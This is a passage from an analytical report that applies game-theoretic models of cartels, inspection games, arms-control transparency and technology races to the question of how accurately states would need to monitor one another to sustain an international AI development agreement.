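Shorter periods contain less evidence. Whether this lowers the likelihood ratio depends on the kind of evidence. The table below applies the cartel model's false-alarm threshold to three kinds of evidence that an AI agreement might use. The rates are invented for illustration, and the table assumes that each side keeps to one choice for the whole interval.

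In the first row, inspectors find signs of an undeclared data centre 0.37 times a year on average if one exists, and 0.05 times a year by mistake if none does. In the second, attestations, such as signed records from AI chips, confirm compliance at irregular times. A complying side produces 12 a year on average and a violator 4, and an alarm sounds if none arrives during the interval. In the third, inspectors read electricity meters. A violation raises the year's power use by two standard deviations, and an alarm sounds if use exceeds the cut-off most favourable to deterrence. Each cell gives the detection probability per interval, followed by the minimum needed for deterrence.

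| Evidence | Judged quarterly | Judged monthly | Judged weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of an undeclared site | 8.8% (needs 5.2%) | 3.0% (needs 1.7%) | 0.71% (needs 0.40%) |
| Absence of attestations | 37% (needs 13%) | 72% (needs 74%) | 93% (needs 159%) |
| High power use | 42% (needs 26%) | 18% (needs 15%) | 0.91% (needs 1.04%) |

Rare alarms that point to cheating, such as discoveries of undeclared sites, can sustain cooperation however often the sides reconsider the agreement. Shorter intervals make discoveries rarer in each period, but they make false discoveries rarer in the same proportion, so the likelihood ratio stays at about 7.

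Attestations that arrive irregularly can support quarterly judgements of compliance but not monthly ones. A complying side would rarely go a whole quarter without sending one, but a week without any would be normal and therefore weak evidence of cheating. With a fixed timetable, a missed deadline could itself serve as an alarm. If honest sides missed 1% of monthly deadlines and violators missed 10%, that alarm would be rare enough for monthly judgement to work.

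Power data fail at short intervals for a different reason. Over three months instead of a year, the effect of a violation falls to a fourth but random variation only halves, so the effect shrinks from two standard deviations to one. Over a week, it is 0.28 standard deviations. Inspectors could set a very high cut-off to avoid false alarms, but they would then almost never detect a violation.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved a much stronger result for two firms that sell identical goods and compete on quantity. The firms cannot collude to restrict output at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and they can respond to it quickly. Two governments that watched live power data might face a similar problem even if they agreed to judge the figures only once a quarter, because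 a government whose readings had been low for two months could cheat in the third with little fear of setting off an alarm.

The result depends partly on what the information reveals about each player. In a cartel that sells identical goods, a low price does not show which firm overproduced. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) covers two-player games in general. When players act frequently, continuous noisy information can provide incentives only through transfers of value from one player to the other. Information that arrives as sudden events can also support punishments that hurt both. A race hurts both sides, so continuous power data would be a poor trigger for a race. But meters can show whose consumption rose. An agreement might therefore respond to high readings from one side by temporarily loosening the other side's limit,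 which would penalise the suspected side and compensate its rival.

Inspectors also need to consider how their data were aggregated. In *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Levine (2005) studied a simple game between a long-run and a short-run player. They found that the prospects for an efficient outcome depend on how the distribution of signals changes as periods shorten. Their later paper, *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* (2009), examines signals that add up many small events, such as sales. Two processes can produce the same smooth, noisy total but support different equilibria because the underlying events differ. A meter reading similarly adds up the work of thousands of chips. If a prohibited training run occasionally caused a distinctive spike, detailed records might show it when a monthly total would not.

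### Choosing when to visit

In repeated-game models, inspections usually happen in every period, but a real inspectorate has a limited number of visits and must decide when to use them, knowing that a violator will try to act at another time. Inspection games model this contest. According to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the first published example was probably Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In Dresher's model, the inspector can examine a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban or items from an assembly line under a limit on military production.

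The order matters because an unused inspection continues to deter. Suppose an inspector can examine only one of two successive seismic events, and a violator gains 1 from a hidden test and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always examined the same event, the violator could safely test during the other. The best plan is to examine the first event with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

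Later models differ in the inspectors' goal. In some, which Avenhaus and Krieger call "playing for time", earlier detection is always better. In others, detection counts only if it comes within a critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines this as the longest that detecting a violation can take if the agreement's objectives are to be met. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets such times for different nuclear materials. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be the response window, the time within which a finding must arrive for the other side to undo the advantage of a secret advance.

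The benefit of unpredictable visits is clearest in the first kind of model. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year always reveals a violation, and inspectors can also make a few visits during the year that detect any violation already under way. The violator chooses when to start and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. The table gives the average time to detection when both sides choose their best strategies.

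| Extra visits per year | The violator can see each visit | The violator cannot see the visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |

With one scheduled visit, the best date is the middle of the year. A violator can start in January or just after the visit, and either way it has six months before detection. If the violator can neither predict nor observe the visit, the inspectors choose a random date in the first 63% of the year, with later dates more likely. The violator then can't wait for the visit to pass, and any start date in the same range gives it an average of 4.4 months before detection. With more visits, hiding them cuts the detection time nearly in half.

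Surprise alone does not produce this advantage, because a violator that sees inspectors arrive can start as soon as they leave. Avenhaus and Krieger show that, in this case, the inspectorate loses nothing by announcing its schedule. Their model fixes the number of visits, and the violator knows it. Human auditors at an AI laboratory would be visible to their hosts, so random dates would lose their main value unless other visits could follow at any time. Satellite images or remote measurements, however, could leave a violator unsure whether anyone had looked.

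More visits are needed if each one can miss violations. If there are k visible visits a year and each has a detection probability p, the average detection time is 1/(1 + kp) years. A target of four months requires kp = 2, which means, for example, two perfect visits or four visits with p = 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, point out that an inspectorate can use such results to calculate the detection time its present inspections achieve, or to work out the visits and accuracy needed to reach a target.

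The models add a penalty to test whether a violator would be deterred. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, assumes that the gain from a violation grows with the time it stays undetected, while the penalty is fixed. With one perfect extra visit and no false alarms, the penalty must outweigh six months of gains if the violator can see the visit, but only 4.4 months if it can't. Hidden inspections can deter with a smaller penalty. Unlike the repeated-game models, these models take the penalty as given and do not cover whether the other side would want to impose it.

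False alarms limit what additional visits can achieve here too. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a game in which the potential violator sees each visit and each false alarm leaves both sides worse off. In a numerical example of this game from Avenhaus and Krieger, a visit misses 80% of violations and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and the penalty is less than a fifth of the gain from a violation lasting the whole period. No number of visits deters violation in this example, because each extra visit adds another chance of a false alarm, which lowers the payoff from complying.

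## The arms control model: how much transparency each side can accept

More inspection catches more violations, but it also reveals information unrelated to compliance. A visit to a missile factory can show how many permitted missiles it builds, and an audit of an AI laboratory can show how its engineers train their models. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but too much would endanger the state under inspection.

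### The two states and their choices

Coe and Vaynman's model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. They dispute something they could divide, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and may then secretly invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability a. A learns of a success at once and detects a failed attempt with probability p, which is higher when B is open.

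Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may respond with war or an arms race. All of this wastes resources, so a deal creates a surplus, D, which A can use to reward B for complying. Let N be B's gain from becoming newly armed, compared with being caught and punished. A "closed" deal, in which A relies on its own intelligence, is possible when

δ[a + (1 − a)p]D ≥ δaN − k.

The left side is the largest reward A could offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by arming. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost. As in the basic model, the inequality sets a minimum for p, and the minimum rises with the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

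If A's intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors, which makes the deal "open". The same inequality must then hold at the higher p, with the punishments adjusted for what A has learned. The deal must also be worth enough in total to give each side at least what it would get by leaving. A could leave and use the inspectors' knowledge to attack or outbuild B, while B could shut the inspectors out and arm openly. A gains more by leaving as the inspectors learn more, so there is a maximum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

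If openness exposed nothing useful, the model would always allow a deal no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because B could accept as much inspection as A needed. This result assumes periods short enough that arming rarely succeeds within one. In an extension where both states can arm, Coe and Vaynman show that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either side. They also treat monitoring as free, although a high enough cost would set another upper limit on it.

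### A range that can be empty

In the running example, let x be the share of B's sites that inspectors may enter. Suppose A's intelligence alone has a 5% chance of detecting a violation each period, and that this chance rises linearly with access to 45% when inspectors may enter every site, so p = 0.05 + 0.4x. At δ = 0.9, deterring B requires a detection probability of at least 11%, so x must be at least 15%.

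For A, permanent restraint is worth 30 and a permanent race 10. If A abandons the agreement openly, B responds at once, and A gets 10 plus any advantage it gained from the inspections. Suppose full access would give A an advantage worth 40, and partial access a proportional share. A then prefers to keep the agreement only if 10 + 40x ≤ 30, so x can be at most 50%. Any level of openness from 15% to 50% would work. (The example leaves out the bargaining over a division and the effect of exposure on B's own payoff in a race.)

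| Situation | Least openness that deters B | Most openness that is safe for B | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exposure: full access is worth 40 to A | 15% | 50% | 15–50% |
| Severe exposure: full access is worth 200 to A | 15% | 10% | none |
| Moderate exposure, but a secret advance is worth 9 to B instead of 5 | 71% | 50% | none |
| Moderate exposure, with a 5% false alarm probability | 40% | 34% | none |
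| Severe exposure, but A's intelligence alone detects 12% of violations | 0% | 10% | 0–10% |

False alarms narrow the range from both ends. As in the cartel model, they raise the detection probability needed to deter B, here from 11% to 21%. They also reduce the agreement's value to A from 30 to 23.8, so A gives up less by exploiting what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain but leave them out of their model. In the last row, A needs no inspectors, and the severity of the exposure no longer matters.

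### The historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted assurance that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence could not provide this, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war. Inspectors could have, but they needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, in effect treating it as an alarm, although Iraq had a strong reason to obstruct the inspectors even if it was complying.

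Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making military ones, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

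The Cold War offers closer comparisons. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately doubted. By the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites could count missile launchers reliably. Coe and Vaynman point out that the negotiators then limited launchers instead of missiles and needed no inspectors.

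The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, did need on-site inspections, because the missiles were mobile and easy to hide. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The final treaty allowed several kinds of inspection, including permanent monitoring of one production plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, an X-ray device could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the treaty was transparent enough.

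These cases support the claim that governments weigh exposure against assurance, and officials do so explicitly in the documents. They are weaker evidence that this trade-off alone decided the outcomes. Before the INF Treaty, for example, inspection methods improved, but Soviet politics also changed. Political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation in the armed forces. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

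### What inspectors could expose in AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It begins with a dispute from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both figures reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

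The most dangerous thing an AI agreement could expose would probably be a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. A state that copied them could run the model without repeating the training. Knowledge of algorithms and training methods would help a rival build more capable models with the same chips. The location of a data centre could help an attacker or saboteur. Large data centres are already visible to satellites, so declaring them would reveal little, but a list of concealed or military sites would be much more sensitive.

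The worked example assumes that exposure grows steadily with access, which may be wrong for model weights. A single visit that gave an inspector a chance to copy them could cause most of the damage. Negotiators might therefore allow broad access to buildings and chip inventories but none to the systems that store weights.

How much access inspectors need also depends on what the agreement limits. They could check a cap on computing power from chip counts and usage records, but to enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, they might have to read the code a laboratory most wants to protect. The laboratory auditors proposed in AI Frontiers would also see such secrets. SALT I avoided a similar problem by limiting something easier to observe from outside.

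Privacy-preserving verification aims to show whether a side is complying while revealing little else, as the X-ray device did. Daley describes chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used without disclosing the training process. Such methods would mainly raise the upper limit on openness. In the severe case in the table, a method that removed three quarters of the exposure would raise that limit from 10% to 40%. The workable range would then be 15% to 40%, even though inspectors would be no better at detecting violations.

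Both sides would have to trust the method. The inspecting state would worry about tampering, and the inspected state would worry that the equipment collected more than agreed. Even after the INF Treaty was in force, the Soviet side complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than allowed. Each side might also suspect an independent inspectorate of bias or infiltration. Daley adds that better AI analysis would detect more violations but also extract more secrets from the same records. An agreed level of access could therefore become less safe over time.

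### When extra information helps a cheater

Even if inspections exposed no military secrets, more information might not always strengthen an agreement. Economists have reached two results that seem to conflict.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that better signals expand the set of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. One signal is better than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Suppose both governments receive a detailed inspection report. If a cruder report would have supported an agreement, they can agree to blur the detailed one with a shared random draw and respond only to the result. They can therefore sustain every agreement possible with the cruder report, and perhaps others.

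Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, found conditions under which better information makes cooperation harder. In their main model, each firm in a cartel has a home market and agrees not to sell in the other firms' markets. A firm can always tell when a rival enters its market, so it does not need its rivals' sales figures to detect cheating. But with those figures, it would know which foreign markets were booming and what price would undercut the local firm. It could then cheat when doing so was most profitable, so the firms must be more patient for the cartel to hold.

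To see the size of such an effect, suppose that in the running example the gain from a secret advance is 1 in half of all periods and 3 in the other half, depending on how a rival's research is going. A government that cannot tell these periods apart expects a gain of 2, and a detection probability of 11% deters it. If inspection reports reveal the rival's progress, the government can wait for a period in which the gain is 3, and deterring it then requires a detection probability of 17%. The reports would strengthen deterrence only if they also raised the detection probability by at least six percentage points.

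The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In Kandori's setting, the underlying conditions do not change, the signals are public and the players base their actions only on those signals. Knowing a detail that both sides ignore does not help either side predict what the other will do. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, conditions change and firms have private information about them. Firms cannot agree to forget what they privately know about a rival's market, and that knowledge makes cheating more profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky present the standard result alongside their own and explain that the setting for each result excludes an effect that drives the other.

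When information helps both to detect cheating and to time it, an intermediate amount can be best. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the same level of precision determines how well a firm can detect entry into its own market and how much it knows about its rival's market. Cooperation requires the same patience at zero and full precision, and less patience anywhere in between. At zero precision, a firm that enters its rival's market but fails to win customers goes unnoticed. At full precision, it can enter when it is sure to win them.

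Some real cartels did limit what their members knew. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so that they all saw only the total. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the members designated to lose when it feared defection, which made the bid harder to undercut. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that cartels may have had other motives for secrecy and that the statistical evidence is weak.

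An AI inspectorate could apply the same principle by reporting whether each side complied but withholding details of its research progress. There was a similar reason to withhold findings in the partnership model.

### Alarms that only one side sees

Governments would also collect their own intelligence, so monitoring would be partly private. Suppose both sides have been expected to comply and only A receives an alarm. If A starts to race while B still complies, A gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 14 at δ = 0.9. If A ignores the alarm and restraint continues, its payoffs are worth 30. So A will ignore the alarm if it is confident that B is complying. But if B expects A to ignore such alarms, nothing deters B from cheating. A public alarm avoids this problem because each side then expects the other to race.

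Kandori (2002), in *Introduction to repeated games with private monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of shared information. Cooperation is still possible in some of them, but with more complicated strategies.

A could make its alarm public by disclosing the evidence. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but the government kept the information to itself.

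In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson write that states deciding whether to disclose intelligence weigh the benefit of incriminating a violator against the harm done when others adapt to what they learn. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States gained diplomatic support by publishing intelligence photographs of Soviet missiles, but a later American assessment concluded that the disclosures had damaged the country's ability to collect intelligence. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations may also weaken an agreement by showing that they are common.

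Secrecy and disbelief both reduce deterrence. Suppose A's intelligence catches 30% of violations per period, but A needs its allies' support before it can resume racing. If A is willing to disclose half of its findings and the allies believe 60% of those, only 9% of violations lead to a response. That is below the 11% needed in the running example, even though A detects violations at nearly three times the required rate.

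An international body could help by receiving intelligence in confidence and checking it with its own inspectors. According to a summary of Carnegie and Carson's study, when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers intelligence sharing critical to verification, despite its risks for intelligence agencies and inspectorates. Iraq illustrates the risk for inspectorates. If the inspected state believes that a rival's spies are guiding the visits, it will regard the same level of access as more dangerous and may accept less of it.

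### How openness changes the danger of a race

Inspections may also reveal how capable each side is, which matters if the agreement fails. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability level and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, and the remainder is its performance in the race. The better a state performs relative to its rival, the more likely it is to win, but if the winner has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both.

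If revealing capabilities shows two states that they are far apart, they compete less and can choose more safety, but if it shows that they are close, each may cut safety sharply to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure this with a parameter m, where the odds of winning equal e raised to the power of m times the lead in performance. In their main numerical illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%, in a model where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44.

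The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. At the enmity level used in that illustration, a capability gap of 0.45 leads to a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leads to a 90% chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the states are never safer when each knows its own capability than when neither does. Their historical examples, such as the missile race of the 1950s, illustrate these effects but do not test them.

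The model covers races without an agreement, but its results are relevant to the payoff R that deters cheating. If inspections reveal that two rivals are close and a small lead would be decisive, both may expect a more dangerous race, which means a lower R. In the running example with δ = 0.9, lowering R from 1 to 0.5 reduces the minimum detection probability from 11% to 9%. S must also be lower for racing to remain a credible response. The agreement becomes easier to enforce, but a false alarm would start a more dangerous race. If inspections instead reveal a wide gap, a race may look safer, and deterring violations would require better detection.

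## Races with a decisive lead: when one undetected violation ends the game

Some critics of an AI pause argue that a threat to resume racing could not deter a secret advance. A state that secretly built a sufficiently capable system could use it to speed up its research until no rival could catch up or punish the violation. On this view, nuclear deterrence is different because a nuclear attack is immediately obvious and the victim can retaliate.

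### The assumption that fails

The basic threshold assumes that a violator who escapes detection returns to its starting position, so its rival can still punish a later violation. If one undetected violation can bring a decisive lead, the violator may instead receive T in every later period, whatever its rival does.

In the basic model, cooperation requires a high enough chance, in each period, that there will be another one. Contrary to some stronger versions of the objection, it does not require any chance that the game will last forever. An agreement with a 10% chance each year of ending for outside reasons is certain to end eventually, yet the minimum detection probability in the earlier example was only about 17%. A decisive lead is a problem because one side can choose to end the game and profits from doing so.

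### Counting the inspections before a win

A secret project takes time, and inspectors may discover it before it succeeds. Suppose they carry out n inspections in that time, each with an independent detection probability p. If any of them finds the project, an open race follows. If they all miss it, the violator wins. Let T, C and R now stand for the value of the whole outcome instead of a payoff per period, and ignore discounting and any gains the violator makes along the way. Complying is at least as good when

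C ≥ (1 − p)ⁿT + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]R,

which rearranges to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ κ, where κ = (T − C)/(T − R).

The left side is the chance that at least one inspection finds the project. It must reach κ, the one-gamble threshold, so each inspection needs a detection probability of at least 1 − (1 − κ)^(1/n).

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1, κ is 0.32, and each of four inspections must catch 9% of violations. If T rises to 10, each must catch 36%. The table keeps C and R fixed and varies the prize and the number of inspections. (T = 4 gives κ = 0.5, as in the running example.)

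| Inspections before the project succeeds | T = 3.2 | T = 4 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 59% | 88% |
| 4 | 9% | 16% | 36% | 65% |
| 12 | 3% | 6% | 14% | 29% |

The possibility of a decisive lead therefore raises the monitoring accuracy needed, often by a lot, but it defeats deterrence only in two extreme cases, when a project succeeds before any finding could lead to a response or when the prize is almost unlimited. If restraint is worth 2.5, T would have to be about 15,000 before four inspections needed 90% accuracy each.

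### Which inspections count

An inspection counts towards n only if its finding arrives while the rival can still undo the advantage. Suppose a secret project takes a year, inspectors visit every three months, and the rival needs six months to respond effectively. Only the first two of the four visits count, so the minimum accuracy per visit rises from 9% to 17% for the smaller prize and from 36% to 59% for the larger one. If the rival needed the full year, no inspection would be early enough.

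Deterrence weakens as a project advances. A violator that has escaped three of four inspections faces only one more, and deterring it then would require a detection probability of 32% or 83%, depending on the size of the prize. Inspectors who barely meet the original threshold can deter a state from starting a project but not from finishing one. For the same reason, a state that joins the agreement with hidden progress, or that can do much of the work through permitted research, needs closer monitoring from the start.

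The formula also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the project. Inspectors who do not know about a site may miss it every time. If there is a 20% chance that a project is somewhere no inspection can reach, the overall chance of finding it cannot exceed 80%. For T = 3.2, this raises the minimum detection chance for each of four inspections from 9% to 12%. For T = 10, deterrence requires an overall chance of 83%, so no number of inspections would be enough.

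False alarms matter too. If each inspection has a false alarm probability q, and any alarm starts a race, the minimum becomes

p ≥ 1 − (1 − q)(1 − κ)^(1/n).

With four inspections and a false-alarm rate of q = 5% per inspection, the minimum detection probability per inspection rises from 9% to 14% for the smaller prize and from 36% to 39% for the larger one. Two honest sides would also have a 19% chance of ending the agreement by mistake by the end of the fourth inspection.

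Critics of a pause also argue that prohibited AI research can look exactly like permitted research until it succeeds. If no available evidence could distinguish the two, p would equal q, and the condition would fail whenever T exceeded C. This would be a more serious problem than a decisive lead being final, because more inspections would not help. The claim is more plausible for work on algorithms, which a small team could do, than for a large training run, which needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

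A related argument is that governments cannot estimate the chance of detection at all, and should therefore choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Complying risks missing a gain of T − C, while cheating risks losing C − R. With T = 10, these regrets are 7.5 and 1.5, so the rule favours cheating. This result assumes that the chance of detection could be zero. If monitoring guaranteed at least a 67% overall chance of detection, or 24% at each of four independent inspections, the greatest regret from complying would fall to 1.5 and the rule would no longer favour cheating.

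### When nobody knows how close the lead is

Researchers rarely know how much work remains before a breakthrough. Let a be the chance per period that an undetected violation produces a decisive lead, after which the violator receives T in every later period. The payoffs are again per period, as in the basic model. A side that cheats once receives T now. It then faces a race with probability p, a permanent lead with probability (1 − p)a, and otherwise a return to restraint. Complying is at least as good when

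δp(C − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) + δ(1 − p)a(T − C).

The last term is the extra temptation created by the chance of a decisive lead. Dividing by δ(C − R) and solving for p gives

p ≥ [g(1 − δ)/δ + ag]/(1 + ag).

If a is zero, this is the basic threshold. The table shows the effect of a in the running example, where g = 1.

| Chance that an undetected violation brings a decisive lead | Minimum p at δ = 0.9 | Minimum p at δ = 0.99 |
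|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 25% | 29% | 21% |
| 100% | 56% | 51% |

Patience alone no longer brings the minimum monitoring accuracy close to zero. A more patient government also cares more about a permanent lead, so the minimum never falls below ag/(1 + ag).

Deterrence can also be harder when it is uncertain how long the project will take to succeed. In the earlier case with T = 10, each of the four inspections needed at least a 36% chance of detecting the project. If the project instead has a one-in-four chance of succeeding after each inspection, it still takes four inspections on average, but the minimum detection chance rises to 56% because some projects succeed after only one or two. For T = 3.2, the minimum rises only from 9% to 10%.

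### Hardware guarantees and the size of the head start

In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) start from the defector's chance of winning instead of the inspectors' chance of detecting a violation. Such a guarantee is a processor, attached to an AI chip, that can prove how the chip has been used or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. In an appendix, they consider when two powers would keep an agreement built on such chips.

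The model sets the value of mutual restraint at 1. If either side defects, a race follows. It ends in a catastrophe with probability P(doom), which leaves both sides with 0. Otherwise one side wins and receives U(W), while the loser gets 0. Let P(W|D) be the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

U(W) × [1 − P(doom)] × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a plausible upper value for U(W) and 10% as a lower value for P(doom). The agreement is then stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, and they reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination.

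Their main argument for stability is that fast verification would limit a defector's head start. If the other side learns of a violation quickly and responds, the defector's chance of winning stays near 50%, but a long secret project could raise it much higher. The model does not show how accurate the verification must be.

We can calculate this accuracy if we also assume that an undetected defector always wins if there is no catastrophe, and that timely detection restores an even race. In the central case, T is then 1.35, C is 1 and R is 0.675, so κ is 52%, almost the same as in the running example.

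| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe | Highest stable chance of winning for the first defector | Minimum overall chance of timely detection | Minimum for each of four inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 52% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 89% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough |

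The results depend heavily on the value of winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a win worth more than about 2.2 times the status quo makes even a fair race preferable to restraint, and better monitoring cannot change that. They estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value a win at between 2 and 10 times the status quo. The agreement therefore depends on governments caring much less about further gains than about keeping what they have.

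One of the appendix's shortcuts, that cooperation is stable for any head start if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), is wrong. The inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which equals 1/U(W) only when U(W) is 2. For a win worth 3, the shortcut puts the threshold at a 33% risk of catastrophe, but the correct figure is 67%. The mistake does not affect the 74% result.

In the model, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie note that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest stable chance of winning in the central case would fall from 74% to 68%. A defector with a large lead could also slow down to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which would make defection more attractive.

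A violator's head start depends on whether the chips only verify compliance or enforce the rules. If they only verify compliance, both sides keep unrestricted computing power and can respond as soon as they discover a violation. The resulting race could be very fast and dangerous, although fear of it might deter cheating. If the chips enforce the rules, a violator must first find a way around them, but its rival's chips remain restricted while it pulls ahead. Physical tampering would probably be slow, but a software flaw that unlocked many chips at once could produce a much larger lead.

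Inspectors could also test the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the formula used for repeated inspections gives a 63% chance that the sample would include at least one. Large-scale prohibited training would need many such devices, but stealing a powerful model might require only one, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

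A state that is ahead may not want to join a restraint agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that joining could still be worthwhile for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. With their central figures, however, racing is worth 1.08 to that leader and restraint is worth 1. The laggard could make up the difference with concessions, since racing is worth only 0.27 to it.

### Sharing technology to keep the threat alive

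*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, July 2022 draft) models an agreement in which the leader makes the concessions. Two states accumulate AI knowledge through research that succeeds at random. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, and neither state knows in advance which one will. The first to reach it receives a lasting benefit, the other suffers a lasting loss, and neither has any further moves. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

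Some agreements are still self-enforcing, even though this kind of ending is supposed to make cooperation impossible. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing. The laggard gains useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Because nobody knows when the race will end, both sides can expect the benefits to continue for some time.

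Sharing technology sometimes works where paying the laggard would not. If the leader only paid, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader instead shares one discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays constant and the laggard can still threaten to race.

When the stakes are high, both states may accept the deal only if the gap between them is moderate. In one numerical example, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. Both states accept the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the leader is one ahead, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more ahead. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 per period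 to 1, no gap led both states to accept, because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

In one extension without monitoring, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if that research causes an accident. Some deals then collapse, but others survive, especially when transformative AI is likely to be far off or accidents are frequent or damaging. A laggard that keeps receiving technology may not think a secret project is worth the expense and risk. In that case, in the basic model's terms, T is no higher than C, so the minimum detection probability is zero.

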